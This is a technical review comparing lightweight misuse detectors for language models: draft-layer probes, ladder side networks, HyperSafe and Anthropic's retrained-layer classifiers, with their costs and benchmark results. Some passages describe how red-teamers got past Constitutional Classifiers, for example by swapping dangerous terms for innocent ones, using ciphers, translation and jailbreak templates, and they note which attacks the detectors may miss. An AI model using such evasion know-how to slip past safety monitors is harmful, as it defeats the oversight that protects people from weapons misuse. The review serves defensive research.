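Leviathan and colleagues mostly used separate small language models for drafting. Many recent systems instead use a single transformer layer that takes the served model's activations as input. Developers train this layer in one of two ways.

In *multi-token prediction* (MTP), developers train the draft layer together with the served model. The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) takes the served model's final hidden state for one token and the embedding (the initial vector) of the next token. It merges them into one vector, passes that through a transformer layer and predicts the token after that. This layer's prediction error is part of the whole model's training loss, so the served model's activations also adapt to the draft layer. To draft further ahead, the layer uses its own output in place of a hidden state that the served model has not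 yet computed. *GLM-5* (2026) reports an average accepted length of 2.76 tokens with four drafting steps, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The alternative is to add a draft layer to a finished model. In *EAGLE-3*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) froze the served model and trained a draft layer that merges activations from a low, a middle and a high layer of that model. During training, they fed the draft layer its own outputs to prepare it to draft several tokens in a row. Their main training data came from about 530,000 conversations, which is far less text than an MTP layer is trained on during pretraining.

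Both kinds keep their own KV cache of the text so far. A detector built on either one can therefore compare the end of a prompt with every earlier token without needing a separately trained attention mechanism.

### A soft prompt in place of the next token

A *soft prompt* is a vector, or a short series of vectors, that replaces word embeddings in a model's input. Developers train its values instead of looking them up for a word. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant used soft prompts to adapt frozen language models to new tasks in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). In models with billions of parameters, this worked about as well as retraining all the weights.

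Speculative Probing applies a soft prompt to the draft layer:

1. The served model processes the text, and the draft layer stores keys and values for each token as part of its normal work.
2. At the last token, the draft layer would normally receive the served model's final hidden state h and the embedding of the next token. The detector replaces that embedding with a soft prompt e₁.
3. The frozen layer merges h and e₁, computes a query from the result and compares it with the cached keys of the whole text. Its output is a vector a₁.
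4. If k is greater than 1, the layer runs again on a₁ and a second soft prompt e₂, and so on for k steps.
5. A linear classifier turns the last output into a probability of harm.

With D for the frozen draft layer and a₀ = h, the whole detector is

aᵢ = D(aᵢ₋₁, eᵢ) for i = 1 to k, and p(harm) = σ(w·aₖ).

Training fits only the soft prompts and the weights w. The query depends on the soft prompt, so training can change which earlier tokens receive the most attention, but not the keys and values, which come from a layer built to predict tokens.

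Zhang and colleagues report about 16,000 to 20,000 trained parameters per task. The formula implies k + 1 vectors as wide as the model for k steps, so the number ranges from 5,120 for one step on Qwen3.5-4B to 24,576 for five steps on Qwen3.5-9B. The detector doesn't disturb drafting, because it reads only tokens the served model has already accepted and deletes its own keys and values afterwards. Several detectors can use the same cache, each with its own soft prompts.

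### The added cost

Zhang and colleagues estimate from operation counts that each additional detector adds under 1 percent overhead, but they report no measurements of running time. In the earlier example of a served model with 14 billion parameters, one run of a draft layer takes roughly 0.8 billion operations. Checking a 1,000-token prompt once with k = 5 therefore takes about 4 billion operations, or 0.014 percent of what the served model needs to read the prompt.

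Scoring an answer after every token takes more compute, because the draft layer then has to run k extra times per token. That adds about 3 percent to the served model's operations with k = 1 and 14 percent with k = 5, which is twice what a guard model with a billion parameters would add.

The paper's further claim that the method takes much less computation than MultiMax, the head that takes maximum scores over all tokens, holds only for long texts. On Qwen3.5-9B, MultiMax takes about 41 million operations for a 50-token prompt, whereas merging the draft layer's two input vectors takes 67 million before the layer itself runs. Both amounts are trivial next to the served model's 900 billion operations.

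All these estimates assume that the operator already uses the draft layer. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) points out that drafting is worthwhile only when the savings from accepted tokens exceed the overhead of the proposals, which depends on the deployment. An operator who had turned drafting off would have to run the layer over the whole text just for the detector. That would add about 3 percent to the served model's operations, similar to one retrained layer.

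*AngelSpec* (2026) reports that a growing number of production model families use MTP layers, and Zhang and colleagues name Qwen3.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Preview among them. For other models, developers can train an EAGLE-3 layer after the model itself has been trained. According to *SpecForge* (2026), this layer is small, but running the served model over the training text often takes most of the compute. *AngelSpec* also describes retraining an existing MTP layer to make drafting faster. An operator who did the same would probably have to retrain any detector that used the old layer.

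### Personal data and contradictory instructions

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the detector could find a short passage in a long document. They inserted text containing personal data into half of about 1,100 documents, cut the documents to 2,048 tokens, and used 1,000 of them to train three detectors on Qwen3.5-9B. An MLP on the average of the last layer's activations classified 72 of the 100 test documents correctly, while MultiMax and Speculative Probing with k = 1 classified all 100 correctly. The MLP had 8.4 million trained parameters and Speculative Probing had about 8,200, so a lack of parameters does not explain the MLP's lower accuracy.

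A detector could pass this test just by flagging any passage that didn't fit its surroundings, because the documents without personal data had no insertions. A perfect result on 100 documents is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent.

In the instruction-contradiction task, the detector compares a user's request with the operator's instructions and decides whether they conflict. In one example, the operator asks for at least 27 highlighted sections and the user for exactly 26. The training set had 5,000 pairs and the test set had 300. On the three Qwen3.5 models, an MLP on the last token scored 78 to 82 percent, Speculative Probing 88 to 92 and MultiMax 91 to 94. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model that received only written instructions, scored 80. With 300 test pairs, each score near 90 percent has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the test can't reliably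 rank the two better methods.

Two further tasks involved classifying the reasoning that models write before they answer. GPT-5.4 supplied the labels for both, and each test set had 200 examples. In detecting reasoning that keeps returning to the same points, Speculative Probing with k = 1 scored 88 to 92 percent on the Qwen models, barely above the MLP's 88 to 90. In detecting reasoning that explores several approaches, it scored 83 to 85 percent, compared with 73 to 77 for the MLP and 82 to 87 for MultiMax.

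Zhang and colleagues report that their method equals or beats MultiMax in eight of 16 combinations of four tasks and four served models. The count reaches eight only if one picks the best of three values of k for each combination after seeing the test scores. With k = 1 throughout, the method equals or beats MultiMax in six combinations.

Extra steps gave no consistent benefit, and k = 1 was the best of the three values in seven combinations. *AngelSpec* and *GLM-5* suggest a possible reason. Developers often train an MTP layer for a single step, with true hidden states as input, so it becomes less reliable when it runs on its own earlier output. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

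### The multilingual safety test

The task closest to misuse detection was classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. The prompts came from *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), which adapted an English safety dataset and translated it into eight other languages. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 prompts for training, 500 for choosing the best training epoch and 500 for testing. Half of the 11,000 prompts were unsafe, and most were shorter than 50 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

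| Served model | MLP, last token | MultiMax | Speculative Probing, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.3 | 80.5 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.1 | 80.5 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.0 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 65.2 | 67.0 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

On the same task, GPT-5.4-mini scored 78.1, and the guard models Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and Llama-Guard-3-8B scored 74.5 and 67.3. The new detectors matched or beat both guard models on the Qwen models, but every version scored below both on MiniCPM4.1-8B, the only tested model with an EAGLE-3 layer. The abstract's claim that the detectors "match or beat" the guard models therefore holds only for the Qwen models. The draft layer may not be the cause of the lower scores, because the MLP, which doesn't use it, also scored much lower on MiniCPM.

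Even on the Qwen models, the draft layer contributes little to the result. The plain MLP was already within about a point of Qwen3Guard, and Speculative Probing added 1 to 4 points. Speculative Probing's largest lead over Qwen3Guard, 3.7 points, is about 18 of the 500 prompts and could be partly chance. Its 11-point lead over Llama Guard is too large to be explained by chance.

However, as in SIREN's comparison with guard models, only the probes were trained on examples with the dataset's own labels, so their lead is weak evidence about the designs. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the model underlying Llama Guard 3, on the dataset's full training data and reached an F1 of 85.2 on its test prompts, compared with 71.8 for Llama Guard. F1 and accuracy are different measures, and the fine-tuned guard had far more training data than the probes. But the 13-point gain shows that training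 on the dataset could account for the probes' entire lead.

Llama Guard had two other disadvantages. First, Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* documentation does not list Arabic, Chinese or Japanese among the eight supported languages. The dataset includes all three, and Zhang and colleagues describe their training portion as heavy in Arabic. Second, the dataset and Meta define harm differently. One of the paper's examples of an unsafe prompt, translated from Arabic, asks whether Joe Biden is an idiot, which does not clearly fall under any of the 14 categories that Meta trained the guard to recognize. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, given the dataset's own instructions, beat Llama Guard with a score of 77.6 without any safety fine-tuning.

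Qwen3Guard's score depends on a setting that *Speculative Probing* doesn't specify. The guard has a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the choice of mode changes F1 by more than 15 points for some languages on one benchmark.

The paper reports neither AUROC nor results at a low false positive rate. If a detector with 78 percent accuracy has the same error rate on safe and unsafe prompts, it flags 22 percent of the safe ones.

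### A different dataset and unseen jailbreaks

In the paper's only out-of-distribution test, Zhang and colleagues took the detectors trained on the multilingual prompts with Qwen3.5-9B and ran them on WildGuardMix without further training. Speculative Probing with k = 2 scored 79.0 percent, about the same as on the multilingual prompts. MultiMax fell from 80.5 to 69.0 percent and the MLP from 74.1 to 69.0 percent.

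This is the paper's strongest result on unfamiliar misuse. A ten-point gap is unlikely to be chance if the paper used the official test set of about 1,700 prompts. It also agrees with Meyoyan and Del Corro's finding that a self-attention head lost less accuracy than simple pooling when the dataset changed. One possible explanation is that the draft layer's attention comes from pretraining, which leaves fewer weights to overfit to a small safety dataset. But the test covers only one served model and one value of k and includes neither guard model, so it supports an advantage over other heads but not over guard models.

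Zhang and colleagues also did not hold out any family of jailbreaks. The multilingual dataset includes synthetic jailbreaks, but the training and test prompts came from the same pool, and they report no separate score for jailbreaks on either dataset. Joshi and colleagues did test their guard model this way. It had an F1 of 88.5 on jailbreak prompts when trained without any of the synthetic jailbreaks, and 91.5 when trained with them. The version trained without them scored lower on ordinary prompts (85.6) than on jailbreaks, so these jailbreaks were probably not very difficult.

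A new kind of misuse would also be hard to train for. Zhang and colleagues say that their method needs thousands of labelled examples per task, and that developers would have to generate them artificially for new or rare threats.

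## Small networks that run beside the served model

Speculative Probing reuses a layer built for drafting and leaves its weights unchanged, but developers build a side network for detection, so they can train all its weights. Krishna and colleagues at Apple studied such networks in the most detail, calling them Disentangled Safety Adapters. "Disentangled" means the detector passes nothing back into the served model's layers, so developers can retrain or replace it without changing how the model works.

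### Three classifiers of increasing capacity

The simplest of the study's three classifiers is a linear probe on one layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, Krishna and colleagues tried every fourth layer and chose the best. They count 7,168 operations for the probe on a 500-token text. That is twice the model's width of 3,584, so the probe reads one vector for the whole text rather than one per token.

The next classifier, a bypass network, uses activations from every layer of the served model. *Res-Tuning* (Jiang et al., 2023) developed the design for adapting models to new tasks. Each layer has a bottleneck beside it, a small network that shrinks a vector to 32 numbers, applies a non-linear function and expands the result to full width. At each layer, the bypass network combines the served model's activation with its own output from the layer below, and a classifier takes the final result as input. Judging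 by the operation count, the bypass network has about 13 million weights. The bottlenecks process each token separately, so the bypass network relies on the served model's attention for context.

The largest classifier is a *ladder* network, which has attention of its own. Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022), in *LST*, introduced the design, short for ladder side-tuning, as a way to adapt large models with little memory. A ladder network is a narrow version of the served model, with one small transformer layer beside each large one. The input to side layer i is

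μᵢDᵢhᵢ + (1 − μᵢ)gᵢ₋₁, where μᵢ = σ(αᵢ/T).

Here hᵢ is the served model's activation at layer i, Dᵢ is a trained matrix that shrinks it to the side network's width, and gᵢ₋₁ is the output of the previous side layer. The gate μᵢ sets the proportions of the mixture. It depends on one trained number, αᵢ, which starts at zero, so each layer begins with an equal mixture. Sung and colleagues set the constant T to 0.1 so that small changes in αᵢ have a large effect.

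Krishna and colleagues made the side network's hidden states 16 times narrower than the main model's, with a width of 224 instead of 3,584. Dividing a matrix's rows and columns by 16 divides its entries by 256, so the side network for a 7-billion-parameter model has only about 25 million parameters. The 28 matrices that connect the two networks by shrinking the main model's activations add another 22.5 million.

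The ladder's many connections appear to be worth including. Sung and colleagues compared the ladder with a side network that had a single connection just before the output and with one that had no connections. The ladder did much better than either on GLUE, a set of eight general language tasks.

### Teaching the side network language first

A side network that starts with random weights would have to learn to process language from a few thousand safety examples. Krishna and colleagues avoided this through distillation, training the small side network to reproduce the next-token probabilities of the larger served model. The side network trained on up to 5.2 billion tokens of general text and then on 500,000 examples of instructions and conversations. It shared the served model's embedding table and output layer.

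Distillation took one and a half to two days on eight A100 GPUs, whereas training a classifier typically took two to three hours. Developers need to distil only once for each served model, and can then train any number of detectors from the same starting point. They might be able to skip distillation by pruning instead, which means initialising the side network with the most important rows and columns of the served model's weight matrices. Sung and colleagues found that pruning gave similar accuracy, although they tested it on general language tasks and not on misuse detection.

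Training a ladder also takes less memory than training a low-rank adapter. To adjust weights inside a model, a training program has to pass the error back through the model's layers, which requires storing intermediate results from the forward pass. With a ladder, the error passes only through the side network. Sung and colleagues used 5.5 gigabytes to train a ladder on T5-base, a small language model, compared with 12.6 for a low-rank adapter and 17.6 for full fine-tuning. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) reports that peak memory typically falls by roughly half.

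The ladder was slightly less accurate in that comparison, with an average GLUE score of 84.1 against 85.3 for the low-rank adapter. Using the saved memory for a larger model raised the ladder's score to 87.1, but the developer of a detector can't do this because the served model is already chosen. These results suggest that a ladder should come close to a guard model made with a low-rank adapter but not beat it.

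### Results with Qwen, Mistral and Gemma

Krishna and colleagues used four served models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained a separate detector for each of four datasets:

- ToxiGen contains statements that may express implicit hate speech. The researchers kept only those that human raters had judged clearly toxic or clearly harmless.
- Aegis 2.0 supplied about 30,000 labelled user prompts for training and 1,960 for testing.
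- BeaverTails contains questions with model responses, and the detector judges the response.
- SummEdits pairs documents with summaries, some of which contain factual errors.

They also trained two guard models for comparison. The small one is the distilled 25-million-parameter network with no connections to the served model. The full-size one is the served model with a low-rank adapter, and it needs its own full pass. The table gives AUROC with Qwen2.5-7B as the served model.

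| Detector | Added operations | ToxiGen | Aegis 2.0 | BeaverTails | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard model | under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | under 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Bypass network | 0.18% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Ladder network | 0.77% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Full-size guard model | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The small guard and the ladder start from the same distilled network, so the difference between them mostly reflects the value of the served model's activations. The difference is largest on SummEdits, where the small guard does little better than chance. A model of that size can hardly compare a summary with a document, but the served model has already done much of the comparison, and even a linear probe can use its activations. Krishna and colleagues report that the largest relative gain over the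 small guard, across all four served models, was 53 percent. But SummEdits tests for factual errors rather than misuse. On Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, the datasets closest to misuse detection, the gain with Qwen2.5-7B was 0.03.

The small guard is also a weak baseline, since it was pretrained on far less text than an ordinary small language model. The study includes no guard between 25 million and 7 billion parameters, although operators who want a separate guard that needs little compute would probably choose one in that range, such as the 800-million-parameter HaloGuard.

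The linear probe did as well as the full-size guard on ToxiGen and Aegis 2.0 and came within 0.01 of it on BeaverTails. A dataset on which the detectors using the least and the most compute score almost the same is a poor test of the benefit of a design in between. The ladder still improved on the probe by 0.03 on both Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, so it ranked 7 percent of harmful-harmless pairs in the wrong order instead of 10 percent. The bypass network achieved only part of this improvement. The rest may come from the ladder's attention, which would fit Meyoyan and Del Corro's results, but the ladder also has more weights and a distilled starting point.

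### Why the ladder beat a full-size guard

The ladder scored higher than the full-size guard on Aegis 2.0, 0.93 to 0.90, which is surprising because the guard can adjust the whole computation of a 7-billion-parameter model. When the served model was Mistral or Gemma, the ladder scored slightly lower than the full-size guard, as the GLUE results suggested it would.

The choice of test prompts cannot easily explain such a large lead with Qwen, but differences in training could. Only the guard received an instruction to say whether the text was harmful. The instruction should help the guard, if anything, but it means the two detectors differed in input as well as design. The search for good training settings was also narrow, since Krishna and colleagues tried only three learning rates and report a single rank, 32, for the guard's adapter. Training a guard without the instruction and over a wider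 range of settings would show whether the ladder still leads.

Results with Mistral and Gemma varied so much between training runs that the researchers trained every detector on these models three times and reported the run that did best on validation data. They did the same for the guard, so the comparison is fair, but the scores reflect a good run rather than a typical one. The paper doesn't report how much the runs' scores differed. An operator who trained a ladder on Mistral once might get a noticeably worse detector.

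For each of the four datasets, the training and test examples come from the same source, so the scores measure how well each design can learn that dataset's labels. A ladder can learn them about as well as a full-size guard while adding less than 1 percent as many operations. The researchers didn't exclude any attack type from training, so the scores don't show how either design would handle a new kind of jailbreak. AUROC also doesn't show how the detectors would perform at a very low false positive rate.

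### Operations and running time

The ladder adds 0.77 percent to the served model's operations for a 500-token text and 0.84 percent for 1,000 tokens. The share rises with length because attention accounts for more of the computation in a narrow network. Reducing the width by a factor of 16 reduces the operations for matrix multiplications by a factor of 256, but those for attention's comparisons between tokens by only 16. By the counting rule used earlier, the ladder would add about 3 percent at 60,000 tokens and no more than 6.25 percent at any length.

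The running time for 32 texts of 1,000 tokens rose by 5.4 percent, from 1.960 to 2.065 seconds. The ladder took about six times as long per operation as the served model.

The main reason is probably that the side layers are narrow. A GPU reaches its full speed only on large matrix multiplications, which keep all its processing units busy. A narrow layer involves about as many separate steps as a wide one, and each step takes a fixed time to start but does little arithmetic. The study's other design, which duplicates the final two layers of Zephyr-7B, supports this explanation. These layers keep their full width, and they added 6.28 percent to the operations and 7.2 percent to the running time, so they ran at nearly the served model's speed.

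Better software could hide some of the delay. Sung and colleagues point out that a side layer needs only the served model's activation at the same level, so it can run while the served model computes its next layer. Krishna and colleagues did not arrange their code this way, and they timed only the processing of complete texts, not token-by-token generation. The fixed delay from 28 additional layers could matter more during generation, because each step involves so little arithmetic. Even so, an overhead of 5 percent is small compared with that of the full-size guard.

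### Using the detector to switch on safer answers

Krishna and colleagues also used a detector to change how the model answers. They trained a second adapter that reads the served model's activations and produces its own scores for the next token. The system mixes the two sets of scores:

softmax(λz + (1 − λ)z′),

where z holds the served model's scores and z′ the adapter's. If the ladder classifier judges the prompt to be safe, λ is 1 and the served model answers alone. If it judges the prompt to be unsafe, the system lowers λ, and at λ = 0 the adapter's scores alone determine each word.

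The served model in this experiment was Zephyr-7B, which had no specific safety training and often complied with harmful requests. The researchers trained the output adapters on human preferences between pairs of answers, and the classifier on Aegis 2.0. They tried two main kinds of output adapter with the classifier. One was an enlarged ladder, which reads the served model's activations through attention, and the other was the pair of duplicated final layers, fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter. The duplicated layers only generate answers here, whereas Anthropic researchers have retrained final layers to detect bioweapons requests.

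In the table, StrongREJECT measures how much a model helps with harmful requests, so a lower score means a safer model. On JailbreakBench, a higher score means a safer model. MT-Bench measures the quality of ordinary conversation, and MMLU measures accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The last two rows use λ = 0 for prompts the classifier flags.

| System | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | MT-Bench | MMLU |
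|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 0.58 | 15 | 7.07 | 51.2 |
| Zephyr-7B with safety fine-tuning | 0.04 | 66 | 6.37 | 46.0 |
| Enlarged ladder, switched on by classifier | 0.04 | 74 | 6.89 | 48.7 |
| Duplicated layers, switched on by classifier | 0.11 | 55 | 7.07 | 50.2 |

Safety fine-tuning changed Zephyr's behaviour on every prompt and lowered its MT-Bench score by 10 percent. The enlarged ladder matched the fine-tuned model's StrongREJECT score while keeping about 98 percent of the MT-Bench score, and the whole system increased the number of operations by less than 2 percent. The duplicated layers kept the full MT-Bench score but reduced harm less, and together with the classifier they increased the number of operations by less than 8 percent.

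The enlarged ladder's low StrongREJECT score may partly reflect poorly written answers. The benchmark gives low scores to useless answers as well as to refusals, and when this adapter ran on all prompts, the quality of its answers fell quickly as λ approached zero. A simpler system would show a fixed refusal whenever the classifier flagged a prompt. Without a comparison to such a system, it is hard to tell how much the output adapter contributes beyond the classifier's decision to use it.

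The experiment indirectly shows how the classifier handles unfamiliar misuse, because it was trained on Aegis 2.0 and then applied to prompts from other sources. When the duplicated layers answered every prompt, they reduced the StrongREJECT score by 86 percent, to about 0.08. When the classifier decided which prompts they answered, the score was 0.11. The difference is consistent with the classifier missing roughly 6 percent of the harmful prompts. This is a respectable result on a new dataset, but the prompts were probably not hard to recognize. The paper mentions no jailbreak techniques in its StrongREJECT test, and from JailbreakBench it used only the list of 100 harmful requests, without the attacks that disguise them.

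The MMLU scores give a similar estimate of false alarms. The enlarged ladder could change an answer only if the classifier flagged the question, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points, so the classifier must have flagged at least 2.5 percent of the exam questions. It probably flagged more, since Zephyr would have got many of the flagged questions wrong anyway. Exam questions differ from real traffic, but this rate is at least six times the 0.38 percent of production traffic that Anthropic's early classifiers refused. An operator who used the classifier to block prompts would need a higher threshold, which would let more harmful requests through.

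### HyperSafe: a side network for each fine-tuned model

A detector that reads activations depends on the model that produced them, but many companies fine-tune a model before deploying it. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's safety training, even if the new data are harmless. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a ladder network that classifies prompts and sends the harmful ones to a refusal.

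The researchers trained a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to avoid training a new side network for each fine-tuned model. For each new model, the developer runs 50 typical prompts and averages the last token's activations at every layer. The hypernetwork converts these averages into a complete side network in under a minute. The side network has 3 to 4 percent as many parameters as the served model, in 12 layers that are each a quarter as wide as the served model's. This makes it considerably larger than Apple's ladder, but it needs to run only on the prompt.

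Aliev and colleagues took harmful training prompts from BeaverTails and tested the system on prompts from AdvBench and HEx-PHI. They also tested it on fine-tuned models that the hypernetwork had not seen. One version of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset, gave harmful answers to 85.6 percent of the AdvBench prompts without the side network and to none with it. This is good evidence that the side network can recognize openly harmful requests from a new source. They report no results for separate families of jailbreaks.

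The comparison with Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion parameters, is less convincing. The paper reports rates of 6.5 percent for the guard and 0.0 percent for HyperSafe on AdvBench, and 53.6 and 0.1 percent on BeaverTails, but the guard's rates and HyperSafe's can't measure the same thing. Without any protection, the fine-tuned Llama models gave harmful answers to between 8.6 and 41.7 percent of the BeaverTails prompts, so the guard's 53.6 percent must count every prompt it missed, whether or not the model then answered harmfully. HyperSafe's rate counts only harmful answers, so it excludes missed prompts that the model refused or answered harmlessly.

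The harmless training examples came from the task each model had been fine-tuned for, such as classifying news articles, while the harmful ones came from BeaverTails. A side network could therefore separate them by flagging anything that did not look like the usual task, and it would still score perfectly on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, which contain only harmful prompts. This is less plausible for models fine-tuned on general instructions, whose harmless prompts are more varied. The researchers measured false alarms through accuracy on the model's own task, which fell by less than a point on average but by 3.5 points for a Llama model that classified news. Testing the side network on harmless requests from outside the task, especially ones on sensitive topics, would show whether it detects harm or merely unfamiliar text.

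## Retraining only the last layers: Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet

A side network has to learn language before it can classify well, but a copy of the served model's last layers starts with that model's weights. Krishna and colleagues used such a copy only to steer answers. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic retrained one to detect requests for help with biological weapons, and compared it with three kinds of linear probe and with guard models of four smaller sizes. All the detectors used models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family.

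### The guard models behind the experiment

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) are guard models trained on synthetic data. The developers write a constitution, which is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes prompts and answers for each category. These examples are translated, paraphrased or placed inside known jailbreaks. To cover a new threat, the developers revise the constitution and generate new data.

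One classifier checks the prompt, and another scores the answer after every token. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of these classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find one prompting method that extracted answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody submitted a method that answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. A later version, based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused little ordinary traffic and still stopped over 95 percent of automated jailbreak attempts. Without the classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 14 percent of them.

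Most of the text these classifiers process comes from prompts. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues counted an average of 19,323 tokens in the prompt and 607 in the answer, so prompts made up 97 percent of the total. This gave Cunningham and colleagues a second reason to study prompt classifiers, besides the possibility of sharing computation.

### Branching off near the top

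Once Cunningham and colleagues had retrained a copy of the last k layers, checking a prompt took four steps:

1. The served model processes the prompt as usual, and the detector reuses the activations from all layers below the branch point.
2. The detector appends a question of about 90 words. The question asks whether the dialogue contains information that could enable biological harm, warns that such content may be disguised as fiction or in code words, and ends with the start of an answer: "The dialog was".
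3. The tokens of the question pass through the shared layers. The retrained layers then process both the prompt and the question.
4. The last retrained layer predicts the next word, which training has taught it to complete as "harmful" or "not".

A simpler design would put a linear head on the retrained layers. Sharma and colleagues had compared linear heads with word prediction on fully retrained models and found that word prediction worked better, especially for prompt classifiers. They suggest this is because word prediction resembles pretraining more closely, adds no new weights that could overfit, and lets the model use the question to determine what to look for.

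Developers could also train the served model itself to classify, which would need no copied layers. But this could make its ordinary answers worse, complicate its training and make the detector harder to update.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes an earlier use of this idea in the chatbot Sparrow. Sparrow's developers froze the lower 64 layers of an 80-layer language model and retrained the upper 16 to judge whether a dialogue broke a rule. The rule model, the models of human preferences and the chatbot could all share the frozen layers. By the k/L rule, each additional model adds about a fifth of the computation of a full pass.

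Cunningham and colleagues branched much later, because early tests had shown that linear probes stayed accurate up to the final layer. They retrained only the last layer, then the last 2, 4, 8 and 16. They set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, in inverse proportion to the number of retrained layers. Retraining a tenth of the model therefore used ten times the learning rate of full retraining.

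### Three probes and four smaller guard models

The three linear probes differ in how they handle the tokens of a prompt. The *mean probe* averages the activations over all tokens and applies its formula to the result. Training it takes little storage because the developer keeps only one vector per prompt, but it tends to miss short harmful passages in long texts.

The *moving-average probe* uses the weights of the mean probe but applies them to each token separately. From the score sₜ of token t, it computes

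mₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5mₜ₋₁, with m₀ = 0,

and takes the highest mₜ as the score for the prompt. Each token counts half as much as the next one, so only the last few tokens matter at any point. Suppose five neighbouring tokens in a prompt of 10,000 have a score of 1 and all others 0. The plain average of the scores is 0.0005, but the moving average climbs from 0.5 to 0.97 over the five tokens. A single token with a score of 1 would raise it only to 0.5, so one odd word is less likely to set off the detector than a whole phrase.

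In the later Gemini tests by Kramár and colleagues, the mean probe missed 70 percent of known jailbreaks absent from the training data, and the moving-average probe missed 3 percent. But the moving-average probe also flagged 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8 percent for the mean probe.

The *suffix probe* appends the same kind of question to the prompt as the one-layer classifier does, then reads the activation at the question's last token. This lets the served model's attention gather the relevant information from the whole prompt at that token. The main difference is that the suffix probe then applies a linear formula, while the one-layer classifier uses a retrained transformer layer.

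The standalone classifiers are smaller Claude 3 Sonnet models, which need about 25, 9, 2 and 0.6 percent of the served model's computation. Cunningham and colleagues retrained all the weights in these models with the same data and objective as the branched classifiers. They also retrained a full copy of the largest model, which shows how much accuracy is lost in the designs that use less computation.

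### Synthetic training prompts and red-team tests

The training set was an early version of the data for the original Constitutional Classifiers. It had about 70,000 prompts, all written by Claude 3.5 models. Half were attempts to get information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless. Transformations of the prompts included jailbreak templates, translation into other languages, ciphers and prefilled openings for the answer. Attempts to teach the model a new cipher also counted as harmful, even when the hidden text was harmless.

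About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biological questions disguised by transformations, only some of which also occurred in training. The other 2,500 came from people who had attacked the original Constitutional Classifiers. These attacks are better evidence about unfamiliar misuse than most of the benchmarks in the preceding cases, because people were trying to get past a real detector, while the training prompts were entirely synthetic.

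The 2,500 prompts may not include the most difficult ones. Cunningham and colleagues included a prompt only if the original answer classifier had flagged the resulting answer as harmful, so the set lacks attacks whose answers this classifier missed. One of the most successful strategies in the attack programme was to replace dangerous terms with innocent-sounding ones, which could produce harmful answers that the classifier would miss.

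The harmless test prompts include OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that look harmful but are not, so false positive rates on this set should be considerably higher than on ordinary traffic.

### Log-space AUROC

False positive rates from 0.1 to 10 percent contribute less than a tenth of an ordinary AUROC, although most of the rates an operator might accept lie in this range. Reporting the true positive rate at a single false positive rate would avoid this problem, but Cunningham and colleagues found this measure too noisy.

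Their *log-space AUROC* covers only false positive rates between 0.001 and 0.1 and spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale. If TPR(f) is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of f, the measure can be written as

(1/ln 100) ∫ TPR(f) df/f, from f = 0.001 to f = 0.1.

The factor 1/ln 100 gives a perfect detector a score of 1. False positive rates from 0.1 to 1 percent count as much as rates from 1 to 10 percent, whereas in an ordinary AUROC they count a tenth as much.

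The new measure separates the two detectors described earlier, which both had an ordinary AUROC of 0.99. The detector that ranks 1 percent of harmless inputs above every harmful input scores 0.50, because it catches no harmful inputs until the false positive rate reaches 1 percent. The detector that misses only the hardest 2 percent of harmful inputs scores 0.98. Random guessing scores about 0.02, compared with 0.5 on ordinary AUROC.

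The measure still stops at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, twice the rate at which Anthropic's later production system flags traffic. The harmless test set is harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

### One retrained layer and a quarter-size guard model

The table lists the detectors from best to worst by log-space AUROC. Cunningham and colleagues withheld the largest model's architecture for commercial reasons, and the costs marked with an asterisk are only illustrative.

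| Detector | Added computation, share of the served model's |
|---|---|
| Largest model, fully retrained | 100% |
| Last layer retrained, about level with the largest standalone classifier | 4.25%* |
| Largest standalone classifier | 25% |
| Second-largest standalone classifier | 9% |
| Moving-average probe, about level with the suffix probe | 0.1%* |
| Suffix probe | 3% |
| Third-largest standalone classifier | 2% |
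| Smallest standalone classifier | 0.6% |
| Mean probe | 0.1%* |

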